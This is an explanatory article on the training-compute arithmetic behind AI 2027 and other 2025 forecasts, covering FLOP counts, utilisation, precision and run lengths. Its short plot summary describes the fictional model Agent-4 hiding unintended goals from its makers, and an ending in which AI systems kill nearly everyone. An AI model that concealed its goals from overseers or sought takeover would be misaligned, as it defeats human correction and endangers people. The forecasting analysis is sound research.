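# Training-compute assumptions in 2025 scenario forecasts of rapid AI progress

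## What the 2025 scenarios forecast and how training compute is counted

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce an AI model. It has grown about a hundred-million-fold over the past decade, and several detailed forecasts of rapid AI progress assume that it will keep growing. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published on 3 April 2025. It is a scenario forecast, a narrative of one possible course of events, with dates and quantities. Most forecasts give a probability or a range of dates, whereas a scenario specifies who does what and in which order, so readers can easily dispute it one step at a time.

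### The scenario and its authors

Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on governance at OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote a similar year-by-year forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which held up well. After leaving the company in 2024, he founded the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. According to its *About Us* page, he, Lifland, Larsen and Dean wrote the content, and Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote it in a livelier style. The team worked forward one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on around 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. Others had already written such scenarios, and the project lists *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* and *A History of the Future* as good examples.

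In AI 2027, the AI agents of mid-2025 are useful but unreliable. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds the world's largest data centres and trains a series of models, Agent-0 to Agent-4, on ever more compute, mainly to automate its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and by March Agent-3 programs better than any human. By the autumn Agent-4 does most of the research while hiding goals its makers did not intend. A committee of officials and executives must then decide whether to slow down. The scenario splits into two endings at this point, and in the one where the race continues, the AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030.

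The AI Futures Project's *Research* page lists five supplements that explain the reasoning behind the scenario's numbers. They cover compute, timelines (when AI will automate coding), takeoff (how fast progress runs from there to superintelligence), the goals of AI systems, and security. The compute supplement is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). In an August 2026 episode of the AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that most of the compute work was done early and went more or less directly into the scenario.

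Lifland also explained there that the authors wanted people to read it as the most plausible story they could write at that level of detail. They knew that many of the details would turn out wrong. Always picking the most likely next event would also have produced a misleading story, because it would never include a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month, even though such an event is slightly more likely than not to happen within two years.

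The year 2027 was close to the authors' mode, the single most likely year, but most of them had a later median, the date by which they gave the event a 50% chance. The medians were later because such forecasts have a long tail on the late side. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder". It defines this as a system that could run, on 5% of the company's compute, thirty times as many agents as the company has research engineers, each doing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2028, and that of three professional forecasters from FutureSearch was 2033.

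The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the team's median forecasts for artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025 and had moved to 2028 by February, two months before *AI 2027* was published. He attributed the change mainly to the argument in the timelines supplement, but said a slowdown in the scaling of pretraining had also shaped his intuitions. Lifland's median at publication was 2031. Alexander disclosed this on publication day in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, explaining that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been a nuisance. He suggested reading the text as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Many readers still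 took it for a confident prediction, so in November 2025 the team added a clarifying note to the foreword of the AI Futures Project's web edition. Their medians have moved again since.

Through the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends straight trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, the scenario has AI speeding up AI research, and AI 2027 calls its forecast for that period much less grounded. Most of the compute projection covers the earlier, better-grounded period.

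### Counting operations from the model

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Careless writers often confuse the two, which relate as distance does to speed.

A language model consists of parameters (or weights), numbers that training adjusts. It reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For such a model a simple rule gives the training compute:

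training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, derives the factor of six by counting operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the model to reduce the error. This requires gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs, so it takes about twice as many operations, or four more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made the rule standard, and *Truncate or Not?* (October 2026), a paper on a newer kind of model, still calls the split into two and four the usual convention.

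Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Training it on 1,000 tokens takes 6 × 405 billion × 1,000, or about 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP. By the same rule, pretraining it on about 15.6 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The rule leaves out the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the earlier ones and requires more computation as texts get longer. This usually makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compared the simple figure for Llama 3.1 405B with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 and found a gap of about 6%. Counting all the parameters could cause a larger error for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them for any given token, so only the active parameters are counted.

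### Pretraining and post-training

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across a very large body of mostly existing text. Post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour, first with example answers and later, increasingly, with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever led to high scores. Learning from example answers used to take little compute. Erben and colleagues put it at roughly 1% of the pretraining compute for Llama 3.1 405B.

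Reinforcement learning makes the count ambiguous, because the model uses compute both to generate attempts and to learn from them. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained in 2017 purely on games against itself, is an extreme case. Producing one move by search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11, some 500 times less. Counting only the weight updates would therefore leave out nearly all of the compute used to train it.

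Conventions differ on what counts as training compute. Erben and colleagues would include generating any data that depends on the model's current state in training, such as games against itself, and exclude generating synthetic data that another developer could reuse. The *Estimation* guide to the AI model database run by Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts pretraining in the main total and records fine-tuning of an existing model in a separate field. Dean groups pretraining and post-training under "training runs" but budgets synthetic data generation separately. The same model can therefore have two or three defensible training-compute totals, and the gap between them widens as post-training grows.

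### Counting operations from the chips

Companies rarely publish parameters and tokens for their best models any more. The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves in practice. It is well below one because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models, and Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% for large runs. Dean assumes 35% for pretraining and 20% for post-training.

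Each method can be used to check the other. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so at full speed the cluster would have needed 27 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 30% to 50% utilisation, it would have needed 54 to 90 days, which fits the two to four months that large runs usually last. Across 23 models with both estimates, the two differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The estimates are therefore good enough for comparing models whose training compute differs by a factor of ten, but poor for judging whether one run was 30% larger than another.

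Because chips differ in speed, forecasters convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total processing speed. Nvidia's later B200 does about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, about 2.5 times as many as an H100, so a thousand B200s count as 2,500 H100-equivalents. The unit suits training but is less suited to generating text with a finished model, where memory speed tends to be the limit.

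A company's fleet is all the chips it owns or rents, wherever they are, while a cluster is a group of chips with connections fast enough to work on a single training run. Dean estimates that OpenAI rented an average of 250,000 H100s through 2024 and had 460,000 by the end of the year, spread over at least three suppliers. Its largest cluster had about 100,000. He therefore based his estimate of its biggest pretraining run on that cluster. OpenAI used the rest of the fleet to serve customers, run experiments and generate data.

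In the scenario, this limit mostly goes away. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe OpenBrain's "cluster" of late 2025 in a footnote as a network of campuses across the United States, with 2.5 million H100-equivalents in all, joined by fibre links fast enough that the campuses work almost as if they were adjacent. With it, the company could train a 10^28 FLOP model in 150 days. The arithmetic holds only if the entire network works on that one run at about 31% utilisation.

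### Precision

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, called its precision. Training has usually used 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers are less precise, and their rounding errors can make training unstable, but the H100 and its successors do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has shown that 8-bit training can work at large scale.

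Training a model takes six times parameters times tokens operations, whether each number has 16 bits or 8. Chips perform these operations faster with 8-bit numbers. Had Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B entirely with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the run would still have used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP but taken half as many days.

Dean writes that the largest training runs of early 2027 will reach about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 4 × 10^28 at 8 bits. Both figures describe the same chips running for the same time, the first with 16-bit arithmetic and the second with 8-bit. Epoch AI counts operations without adjusting for precision, so its database would list a model that used all of this compute in 8-bit form at 4 × 10^28. Comparing that entry with Dean's 2 × 10^28 would make an exactly correct projection look half as large as it should be. Counts of H100-equivalents avoid the problem because they describe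 only the hardware.

### GPT-4 as the yardstick

*AI 2027* measures its fictional models against GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI has not published the figure, which rests on second-hand reports of the hardware, about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and of the training time. These reports are consistent with each other, since at roughly 3 × 10^14 operations per second each, the chips would need 30 days at full speed, or about three months at a third of it, which is the duration Dean gives. Even so, Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" estimate, a grade with a nominal 90% interval that extends a factor of about 31 in either direction. The scenario's multiples of GPT-4 carry this uncertainty, and some are also imprecise. For example, the text calls a 10^28 FLOP run a thousand times GPT-4, but by its own figures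 the run is five hundred times GPT-4. For scale, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP, or five times GPT-4, was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025.

Forecasters cared about these multiples because size had predicted ability unusually well. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* showed in 2020 that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow. Later work extended the idea from prediction error to success on tests. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) models the rate at which a model passes a benchmark as

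−log(pass rate) = E + C₀ / C^α

where C is the pretraining compute, E is a part that no amount of compute removes, and C₀ and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. Suppose, for illustration, that E is zero, α is 0.25 and the model passes 10% of the problems. Ten times the compute would then lift the pass rate to about 27%, and a thousand times to about 66%. The gains are steady but expensive, which is why forecasts of this kind depend on whether anyone can afford the next factor of ten.

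Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of current AI progress to better algorithms, which produce more capable models with the same number of operations. Forecasters combine operations and algorithmic efficiency into a measure called effective compute. A training run with ten times the operations and algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

By 2025 the link between pretraining compute and ability had already weakened. Erben and colleagues name several causes, including models that reason at length before they answer and training on data generated by other models. They found that fine-tuning used about a fifth of the compute for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and brought disproportionately large gains, though they warn that this is a single case. They still think a model needs enough pretraining before such methods work well, and they know of no better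 indicator of ability that a regulator could use before a model's release.

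## The training runs projected in AI 2027 and in other forecasts

The compute projection behind AI 2027 consists of five training runs. Dean calculates the size of each from the world's stock of AI chips, the leading company's share of that stock, the portion of that share used for training, and the length of the run. He counts pretraining and post-training together and assumes 16-bit arithmetic.

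| Model | Training period | Training compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) | Total as a multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 50 |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 | 200 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^28 | 1,000 |
| Agent-3 | Mar 2027 – Aug 2027 | a further 10^28 | 3 × 10^28 | 1,500 |
| Agent-4 | Aug 2027 – Dec 2027 | a further 10^28 | 4 × 10^28 | 2,000 |

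The first three models come from separate training runs. Agent-3 and Agent-4 build on Agent-2, because Dean expects no large pretraining run in 2027. OpenBrain keeps post-training the big model of 2026, and the last two rows of the table add up the compute this uses. In the scenario, it updates Agent-2's weights every day on data generated by the previous day's version, and Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3.

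Dean guesses that a model of Agent-2's size would have about 10 trillion active parameters. He multiplies an estimate of 200 billion for GPT-4o by the square root of 1,000, the ratio of Agent-2's compute to GPT-4's. This gives about 6 trillion, which he rounds up generously to 10 trillion. He also assumes that 40% of the company's training compute in 2026 goes to pretraining, which would be about 8 × 10^27 FLOP for Agent-2. At six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train a 10-trillion-parameter model on about 130 trillion tokens, more than eight times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

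### The run of 10^28 FLOP

One sentence in the scenario seems to contradict the table. In the chapter on late 2025, the AI Futures Project writes that OpenBrain will be able to train a model with 10^28 FLOP once its new data centres are running. Agent-1 is the next model in the story, so a reader could easily assume it was trained with 10^28 FLOP rather than 4 × 10^27.

The larger figure is the compute OpenBrain's whole network of 2.5 million H100-equivalents could supply in 150 days if it did nothing else. In Dean's table, the company averages about 1.6 million H100-equivalents while it trains Agent-1 and uses 40% of them for training. That is about 650,000, or 26% of the full network. The run lasts eight months, which is 1.6 times 150 days.

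0.26 × 1.6 × 10^28 ≈ 4 × 10^27

The two figures therefore agree. In the table, Agent-2 is the first run to pass 10^28.

### An ordinary growth rate from a high starting point

OpenBrain finishes Agent-0 in May 2025 and Agent-2 in March 2027. Over those 22 months, training compute grows twentyfold, which as a yearly rate is

20^(12/22) ≈ 5.1

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at 4.6 times a year. Over 22 months, that trend multiplies compute by 16, which would have put Agent-2 at 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP. The difference between this and AI 2027's figure is smaller than the error in most estimates of a single model's compute.

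The growth is also uneven, at about 6.3 times a year from Agent-0 to Agent-1 and about 4.4 times a year from Agent-1 to Agent-2. During the rest of 2027 the running total only doubles, a rate of about 2.5 times a year. Training compute therefore grows most slowly in the months when AI research in the story speeds up most. By then the acceleration comes from algorithms, and Dean assigns most of the new chips to uses other than training. Research experiments take up 6% of the company's compute in 2026 and 35% at the end of 2027.

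AI 2027's assumption about starting compute is bolder than its assumption about growth. According to the scenario, Agent-0's training was almost complete, at 10^27 FLOP, when the scenario appeared in April 2025. Epoch AI had recorded its first model above 10^26 FLOP only two months earlier.

How high 10^27 FLOP looks depends on where the trend line begins. If it begins with GPT-4 in March 2023, growth of 4.6 times a year reaches 10^27 around October 2025. That fits AI 2027, in which Agent-0 is OpenBrain's latest public model at the end of 2025. But GPT-4's own figure is uncertain, and the models released over the following year and a half fell well below the line. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, treat GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as the largest model released in 2024. At the same growth rate, a line from GPT-4o in May 2024 reaches 10^27 in mid-2026 and 2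 × 10^28 in mid-2028, more than a year after Agent-2.

Dean's reason for the higher line was his estimate that OpenAI had already used 100,000 H100s for four months of 2024 on a pretraining run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That would be eight times GPT-4o's compute, and no company released a model of that size in 2024. If he was right, released models lagged well behind what the leading company was training. The level of the forecast therefore depends on training runs that he inferred from chips and spending, and that nobody outside the company could check.

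The scenario's claims about what these models do are even bolder. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and by December the company has a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A trend in training compute can support the projected size of the runs, but it is not evidence for those effects.

### Forecasts from clusters and from supply

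*Situational Awareness*, a well-known forerunner of AI 2027, was published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. It argues that AI systems could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. It projects that the computing capacity of the largest training cluster will grow tenfold every two years, from about 10,000 H100-equivalents for GPT-4 in 2022 to 100 million in 2030. The power the cluster draws is projected to rise from 10 megawatts in 2022 to 1 gigawatt in 2026 and 100 gigawatts in 2030, more than a fifth of American electricity production.

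Tenfold growth every two years is about 3.2 times a year, close to the 3.4 that Dean projects for the leading company's total compute. Aschenbrenner's 2028 cluster is a thousand times the size of the one that trained GPT-4, so a training run of the same length on it would use about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Dean projects the same training compute for Agent-2, about a year earlier.

Epoch AI later redid part of this calculation with newer data and found that a data centre of the size expected for about 2028 could train a model roughly ten times larger than Aschenbrenner had estimated. Epoch AI mainly examined how large a training run the American government could arrange by pooling companies' chips in a national project. Such a project could train a model using more than 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, at a yearly cost that would be a smaller share of GDP than NASA's budget was during the Apollo programme.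 Pooling the chips alone would bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. Epoch AI raises the objection that a government might start such a project only in a war, for example over Taiwan, where most of the chips come from.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the supply of power, chips and other inputs through 2030 and the largest training run that each would allow. It assumed that runs would last two to nine months and that a single developer could gather 10% to 40% of the available supply. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. AI 2027 is well ahead of the pace needed to reach that size. A company that had trained Agent-2 in March 2027 could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 if its runs doubled in size each year.

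### Forecasts of how many large models there will be

Two other projections from the spring of 2025 estimated how many models will exceed the training-compute thresholds in laws such as the EU's AI Act. Regulators need these estimates because the laws impose duties on developers whose models exceed a threshold. To make them, a forecaster must first project the largest training run.

Epoch AI multiplies three trends. Spending on hardware for the largest run grows about threefold a year, performance per dollar about 1.3-fold, and the length of the run about 1.13-fold from a starting point of 100 days. Their product is roughly the 4.6-fold yearly trend. The median projection ends with a $200 billion training cluster in 2030. The team lowered this from $300 billion in the first draft after finding that the higher figure implied more electricity than the world was likely to have for AI. Spending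 stalls at $30 billion in the conservative projection and reaches $1 trillion in the aggressive one. The first model trained with more than 10^28 FLOP comes in 2028 in the median projection, 2027 in the aggressive one and 2029 in the conservative one.

Much of the gap between that median and AI 2027 comes from run length. Agent-2 trains for a full year, whereas the largest run of early 2027 would last only about 130 days on Epoch AI's median trend. In 130 days, Agent-2's chips would perform about 7 × 10^27 FLOP, below the 10^28 line. The comparison is rough, since Dean's year includes post-training. Still, competition makes year-long runs unattractive. In its forecast of training's power demand, Epoch AI expects run lengths to grow by only 10–20% a year, down from 26–50% in the past, because developers want to try out new ideas quickly.

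Kumar and Manning start from total compute. They use a growth rate of about 4.1 times a year, a weighted average of Dean's 3.4 and the 6.3 they measure in the training compute of models from 2017 to 2023, with Dean's rate given three times the weight. They then assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. The largest run takes between 5% and 50% of this training compute, with a middle value of about 16%, and the rest is divided among smaller models in the same proportions as in earlier years.

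They take most of their growth rate from Dean, but their results are far below his. They expect no model above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2025, even at the 95th percentile. Their median is two such models by the end of 2026 and ten by the end of 2027. No model passes 10^28 before 2028, when the median is three. Their 90% intervals therefore exclude Agent-0 in 2025 and Agent-2 in early 2027, unless the company did not release those models.

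The intervals are probably too narrow. They cover uncertainty in the forecast's parameters, but Kumar and Manning warn that they leave out error from the database listing only notable models. The forecast correctly reproduces the number of large models from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak check because its parameters were fitted to the same years.

Their starting point explains most of the disagreement with Dean. GPT-4o accounts for about a tenth of the training compute that they count for 2024, so their total is about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Dean estimates that OpenAI alone used about 10^27 FLOP for training that year, two and a half times as much. A database of released models misses abandoned runs, models still in training and much of the post-training. But Dean assigns all the training compute that the leading company uses in a given period to one model, so a company that trained several models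 at once or restarted a failed run would have a smaller flagship than his table shows.

### Scenarios with similar runs and different endings

Few scenarios give the size of their training runs. *The future of AI*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, presents five scenarios to help European officials test their policies against different futures. Two of them include figures with dates.

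In the *Plateau* scenario, the largest public models of mid-2026 have used well over 10^27 FLOP, more than a hundred times GPT-4's compute, in data centres that investors funded before an economic downturn. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, starts a run five times larger than that of any public model. If GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the new run uses at least 10^28. This is within a factor of about two of Agent-2's compute in AI 2027, and only a few months later. In one ending, the run brings modest gains, and investors abandon the field in an AI winter. In the other, it produces reliable agents. Four months later a rival company releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and after researchers break its safeguards, hackers use it for large-scale crime. AI 2027 projects a superhuman coder at about the same time and with about the same compute.

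In *Big AI*, a few American companies dominate the market, and in one of its endings observers expect these companies' training runs to pass 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027. AI agents speed up research by 50% by early 2026, as Agent-1 does for OpenBrain. Yet at the end of 2027 the agents still resemble interns, who can manage projects of several hours but need frequent guidance. The main narratives of two other scenarios, *Diplomacy* and *Arms race*, don't give the size of any training run. The only compute figure in *Diplomacy* comes from a 2029 agreement between the United States and China to ban open models trained with more than 10^27 FLOP.

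| Forecast | Date | Largest run or cluster | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | 2026 | 1 million H100e, 1 GW | Tenfold growth every two years |
| | 2028 | 10 million H100e, 10 GW | |
| | 2030 | 100 million H100e, 100 GW | |
| Epoch AI, limits to scaling | 2030 | 2 × 10^29 FLOP feasible | Supply of power, chips and other inputs |
| Dean (AI 2027) | May 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | Chip stock, company share, training share, run length |
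| | Feb 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | |
| | Mar 2027 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | |
| Kumar and Manning, median | 2026 | First models above 10^27 FLOP | Total compute, divided as in past years |
| | 2028 | First models above 10^28 FLOP | |
| Epoch AI, model counts | 2028 (range 2027–2029) | First model above 10^28 FLOP | Trends in spending, chip prices and run length |
| Epoch AI, national project | End of 2027 | More than 10^29 FLOP | Government pools the companies' chips |
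| Centre for Future Generations, *Plateau* | Mid-2026 | Well over 10^27 FLOP | Data centres already under construction |
| | Early 2027 | Five times the largest public model | One company's last bet on scale |
| Centre for Future Generations, *Big AI* | End of 2027 | More than 10^28 FLOP | A few companies with ample capital |
| Centre for Future Generations, *Diplomacy* and *Arms race* | – | No figure for any run | – |

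In AI 2027, the leading company alone uses about as much power for training in 2026 as Epoch AI's median projection implies for all notable models in the world. Epoch AI calculated that the training runs in that projection would together need about 1 gigawatt, and those in its aggressive projection about 5. Dean projects that the leading company will use an average of 4 million H100-equivalents that year, at 700 watts each, with 40% of them on training, which comes to 1.1 gigawatts.

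The 2025 forecasts also drew on each other. Dean took his rate of chip improvement from Epoch AI, Kumar and Manning used Dean's growth rate and Epoch AI's database, and Dean commented on a draft of Epoch AI's projection. Their similar growth rates are therefore weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be.

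## How AI 2027 calculates the size of a training run

Dean calculates the size of every run in AI 2027 with one multiplication:

training compute = world stock of H100e × company's share × part used for training × seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s × utilisation

Multiplying the stock of chips by a company's share and by the part used for training gives the number of H100-equivalents that train the model. Dean forecasts the stock from chip production and the share from companies' spending and rental contracts. The other factors convert the number of chips into a number of operations.

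### Reproducing the published figures

Dean expects the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents while OpenBrain trains Agent-1. OpenBrain uses 9% of them and puts 40% of its share into training:

18,000,000 × 0.09 × 0.40 = 648,000 H100e

The training period, July 2025 to February 2026, lasts eight months, or about 2.1 × 10^7 seconds. Dean's table of the company's yearly compute budget assumes 30% utilisation, and at that rate

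648,000 × 2.1 × 10^7 × 10^15 × 0.30 ≈ 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP

which matches the published 4 × 10^27. For Agent-2 the stock is 38 million, the share 14% and the part used for training 36%, a figure between the 40% Dean assumes for 2026 and the 30% he assumes for early 2027. That makes 1.9 million H100-equivalents. Over twelve months they perform 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP, which Dean rounds to 2 × 10^28.

| Model | World stock (H100e) | Company's share | Part used for training | H100e on training | Months | Result at 30% (FLOP) | Published (FLOP) |
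|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | 10M | 6% | 40% | 240,000 | 8 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Agent-1 | 18M | 9% | 40% | 648,000 | 8 | 4.1 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 |
| Agent-2 | 38M | 14% | 36% | 1.9M | 12 | 1.8 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^28 |
| Agent-3 | 60M | 16% | 24% | 2.3M | 6 | 1.1 × 10^28 | a further 10^28 |
| Agent-4 | 80M | 18% | 20% | 2.9M | 5 | 1.1 × 10^28 | a further 10^28 |

Agent-0 is the exception. The calculation from its chips gives 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 50% more than the published 10^27. Assuming 20% utilisation would give the published figure exactly. Taking 40% of the 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP that Dean estimates OpenAI used for all purposes in 2024 would also give that figure, so he may have carried it over from that year's compute budget.

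The gap is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it changes the growth rate. With the recalculated figures, training compute grows twelvefold from Agent-0 to Agent-2, or by a factor of 3.9 a year instead of 5.1. Epoch AI's trend is 4.6. The formula therefore gives fairly conservative growth from a starting point even higher than the one Dean published.

The AI Futures Project allows 150 days to train a 10^28 FLOP model, assuming that OpenBrain uses its whole network of 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If OpenBrain used only the 40% that Dean allots to training, or one million H100-equivalents, the run would take 386 days at 30% utilisation. The figure of 2.5 million is also rather high. It is 14% of Dean's estimate of the world stock at the end of 2025, but he gives OpenBrain only 9% during Agent-1's training.

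### Utilisation

Dean uses 40% utilisation in his graph of the leading company's growth, 30% in the yearly budgets and, in a footnote, 35% for pretraining and 20% for post-training. On the LessWrong forum, where he comments as romeo, he gave a rule of thumb that one H100 performs 10^21 FLOP a month, which also assumes 40%. At 30% the figure is about 8 × 10^20.

The flat 30% rate is close to an average of the two rates in the footnote. Dean estimates that OpenAI used 60% of its 2024 training compute for pretraining and 40% for post-training, which gives a weighted average of 29%. He expects post-training's share to rise to 60% in 2026 and at least 90% in 2027, which lowers the average to 26% and then to about 21%. At those rates, Agent-2 takes about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, and Agent-3 and Agent-4 each add about 8 × 10^27, nearly 30% less than at the flat rate. Dean's assumptions thus imply somewhat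 smaller runs than his table shows, with the largest gap at the end of the scenario.

Measurements from real runs tend to be lower still. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the developer Reflection, covers a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. Pretraining achieved 21% of the chips' 16-bit peak while it ran steadily, and 18% including the slow steps after restarts. These figures come from one developer and a small run. At six operations per active parameter per token, Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, some 6,000 times less than Agent-2's total. A company that spends billions on a run has more reason to tune it, but Reflection's figure was measured on recent chips, unlike the assumed 35%.

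Post-training utilisation is harder to estimate. In reinforcement learning the chips spend much of their time generating text, which uses only a small part of their arithmetic speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in its main text and 1% to 10% in its appendix. Dean's 20% is at the top of the first range and above the second. If post-training achieved only 10% on the same chips, the blended rate for 2026 would be 20% and Agent-2 would come to 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP. At 5% it would be 10^28, half the published figure.

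Reflection ran Beam's reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, equivalent to about 26,000 H100s. If all the chips ran throughout at Dean's 20%, they performed about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, four times as much as pretraining. At 5%, the two phases used about the same amount of compute. Beam's total training compute is therefore 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the 20% rate or 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP at the 5% rate, and developers seldom publish this rate.

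For pretraining alone, the uncertainty about utilisation is tolerable. Epoch AI still gives an estimate its most reliable grade, a nominal error of no more than a factor of three, when only the utilisation is missing. As post-training's share of compute grows, the uncertain utilisation rate applies to more of the total.

### Precision

Dean's 16-bit totals would double if the chips trained with 8-bit numbers, but that factor applies to the H100 and Blackwell chips and may not apply to others. For the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, Denain and Wu use an 8-bit peak speed only about 1.5 times the 16-bit one. Nvidia's Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, according to Nesov's LessWrong forecast *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026). He takes this as a sign that Nvidia expects even the largest models to train at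 8 bits, and he uses 8-bit figures in all his own projections.

For Rubin chips, even the number of H100-equivalents depends on the precision the company uses. One Rubin processor die does about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, twice the speed of an H100. At 8 bits it does 8.75 × 10^15, more than four times the speed of an H100 at 8 bits. A fleet that counts as one million H100-equivalents at 16 bits would thus count as more than two million at 8 bits. This barely affects the projections for 2025 and 2026, since Dean expects Rubin to be in widest use in 2027 and 2028.

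Not all developers have moved to 8 bits. Among the MiniMax and Z.ai models that Denain and Wu studied, developers reported 8-bit training only for MiniMax-M2. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia researchers pretrained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with 4-bit numbers and reached about the same accuracy as with 8-bit ones. Blackwell chips do four times as many 4-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the work that Dean records as 2 × 10^28 FLOP would come to 8 × 10^28 FLOP at 4 bits on Blackwells.

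A utilisation figure also depends on the precision of the peak speed it is measured against. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures the speed of 4-bit training as a percentage of the chip's 16-bit peak, so its utilisation can exceed 100%. An 8-bit run at 30% of the 8-bit peak is at 60% of the 16-bit peak, because the 8-bit peak is twice as high. Multiplying that 60% by the 8-bit peak counts the gain from lower precision twice. Dean avoids this error because his peak speed and utilisation both refer to 16 bits.

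### The nine-month limit

Dean assumes that training lasts eight months for Agent-0 and Agent-1 and twelve months for Agent-2. Epoch AI has argued that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, set out the reasoning. They consider a developer with a fixed budget who wants a finished model by a deadline T and must choose a start date S. An early start gives the run more time. A late start gives it better chips for the same money. If chips' performance per dollar grows at a continuous yearly rate g from an initial value H₀, then

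compute per dollar = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

Delaying the start raises the exponential term and shrinks the time left. The two effects cancel when

T − S = 1/g

so the best length for a run is one divided by the growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues put g at 0.28 a year for hardware alone, which gives 3.6 years.

Other reasons to delay a run also shorten its best length. Algorithms improve, and a developer largely fixes the training recipe at the start, so a later run can use better algorithms. Budgets also grow, which favors waiting if the developer must buy every chip before the run begins. With hardware, algorithms and budgets combined, the best length falls to 6.5 months. In practice, a developer can buy more chips during the run as its budget grows, so it doesn't have to delay the start. When Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026, the best length rose to 10.2 months.

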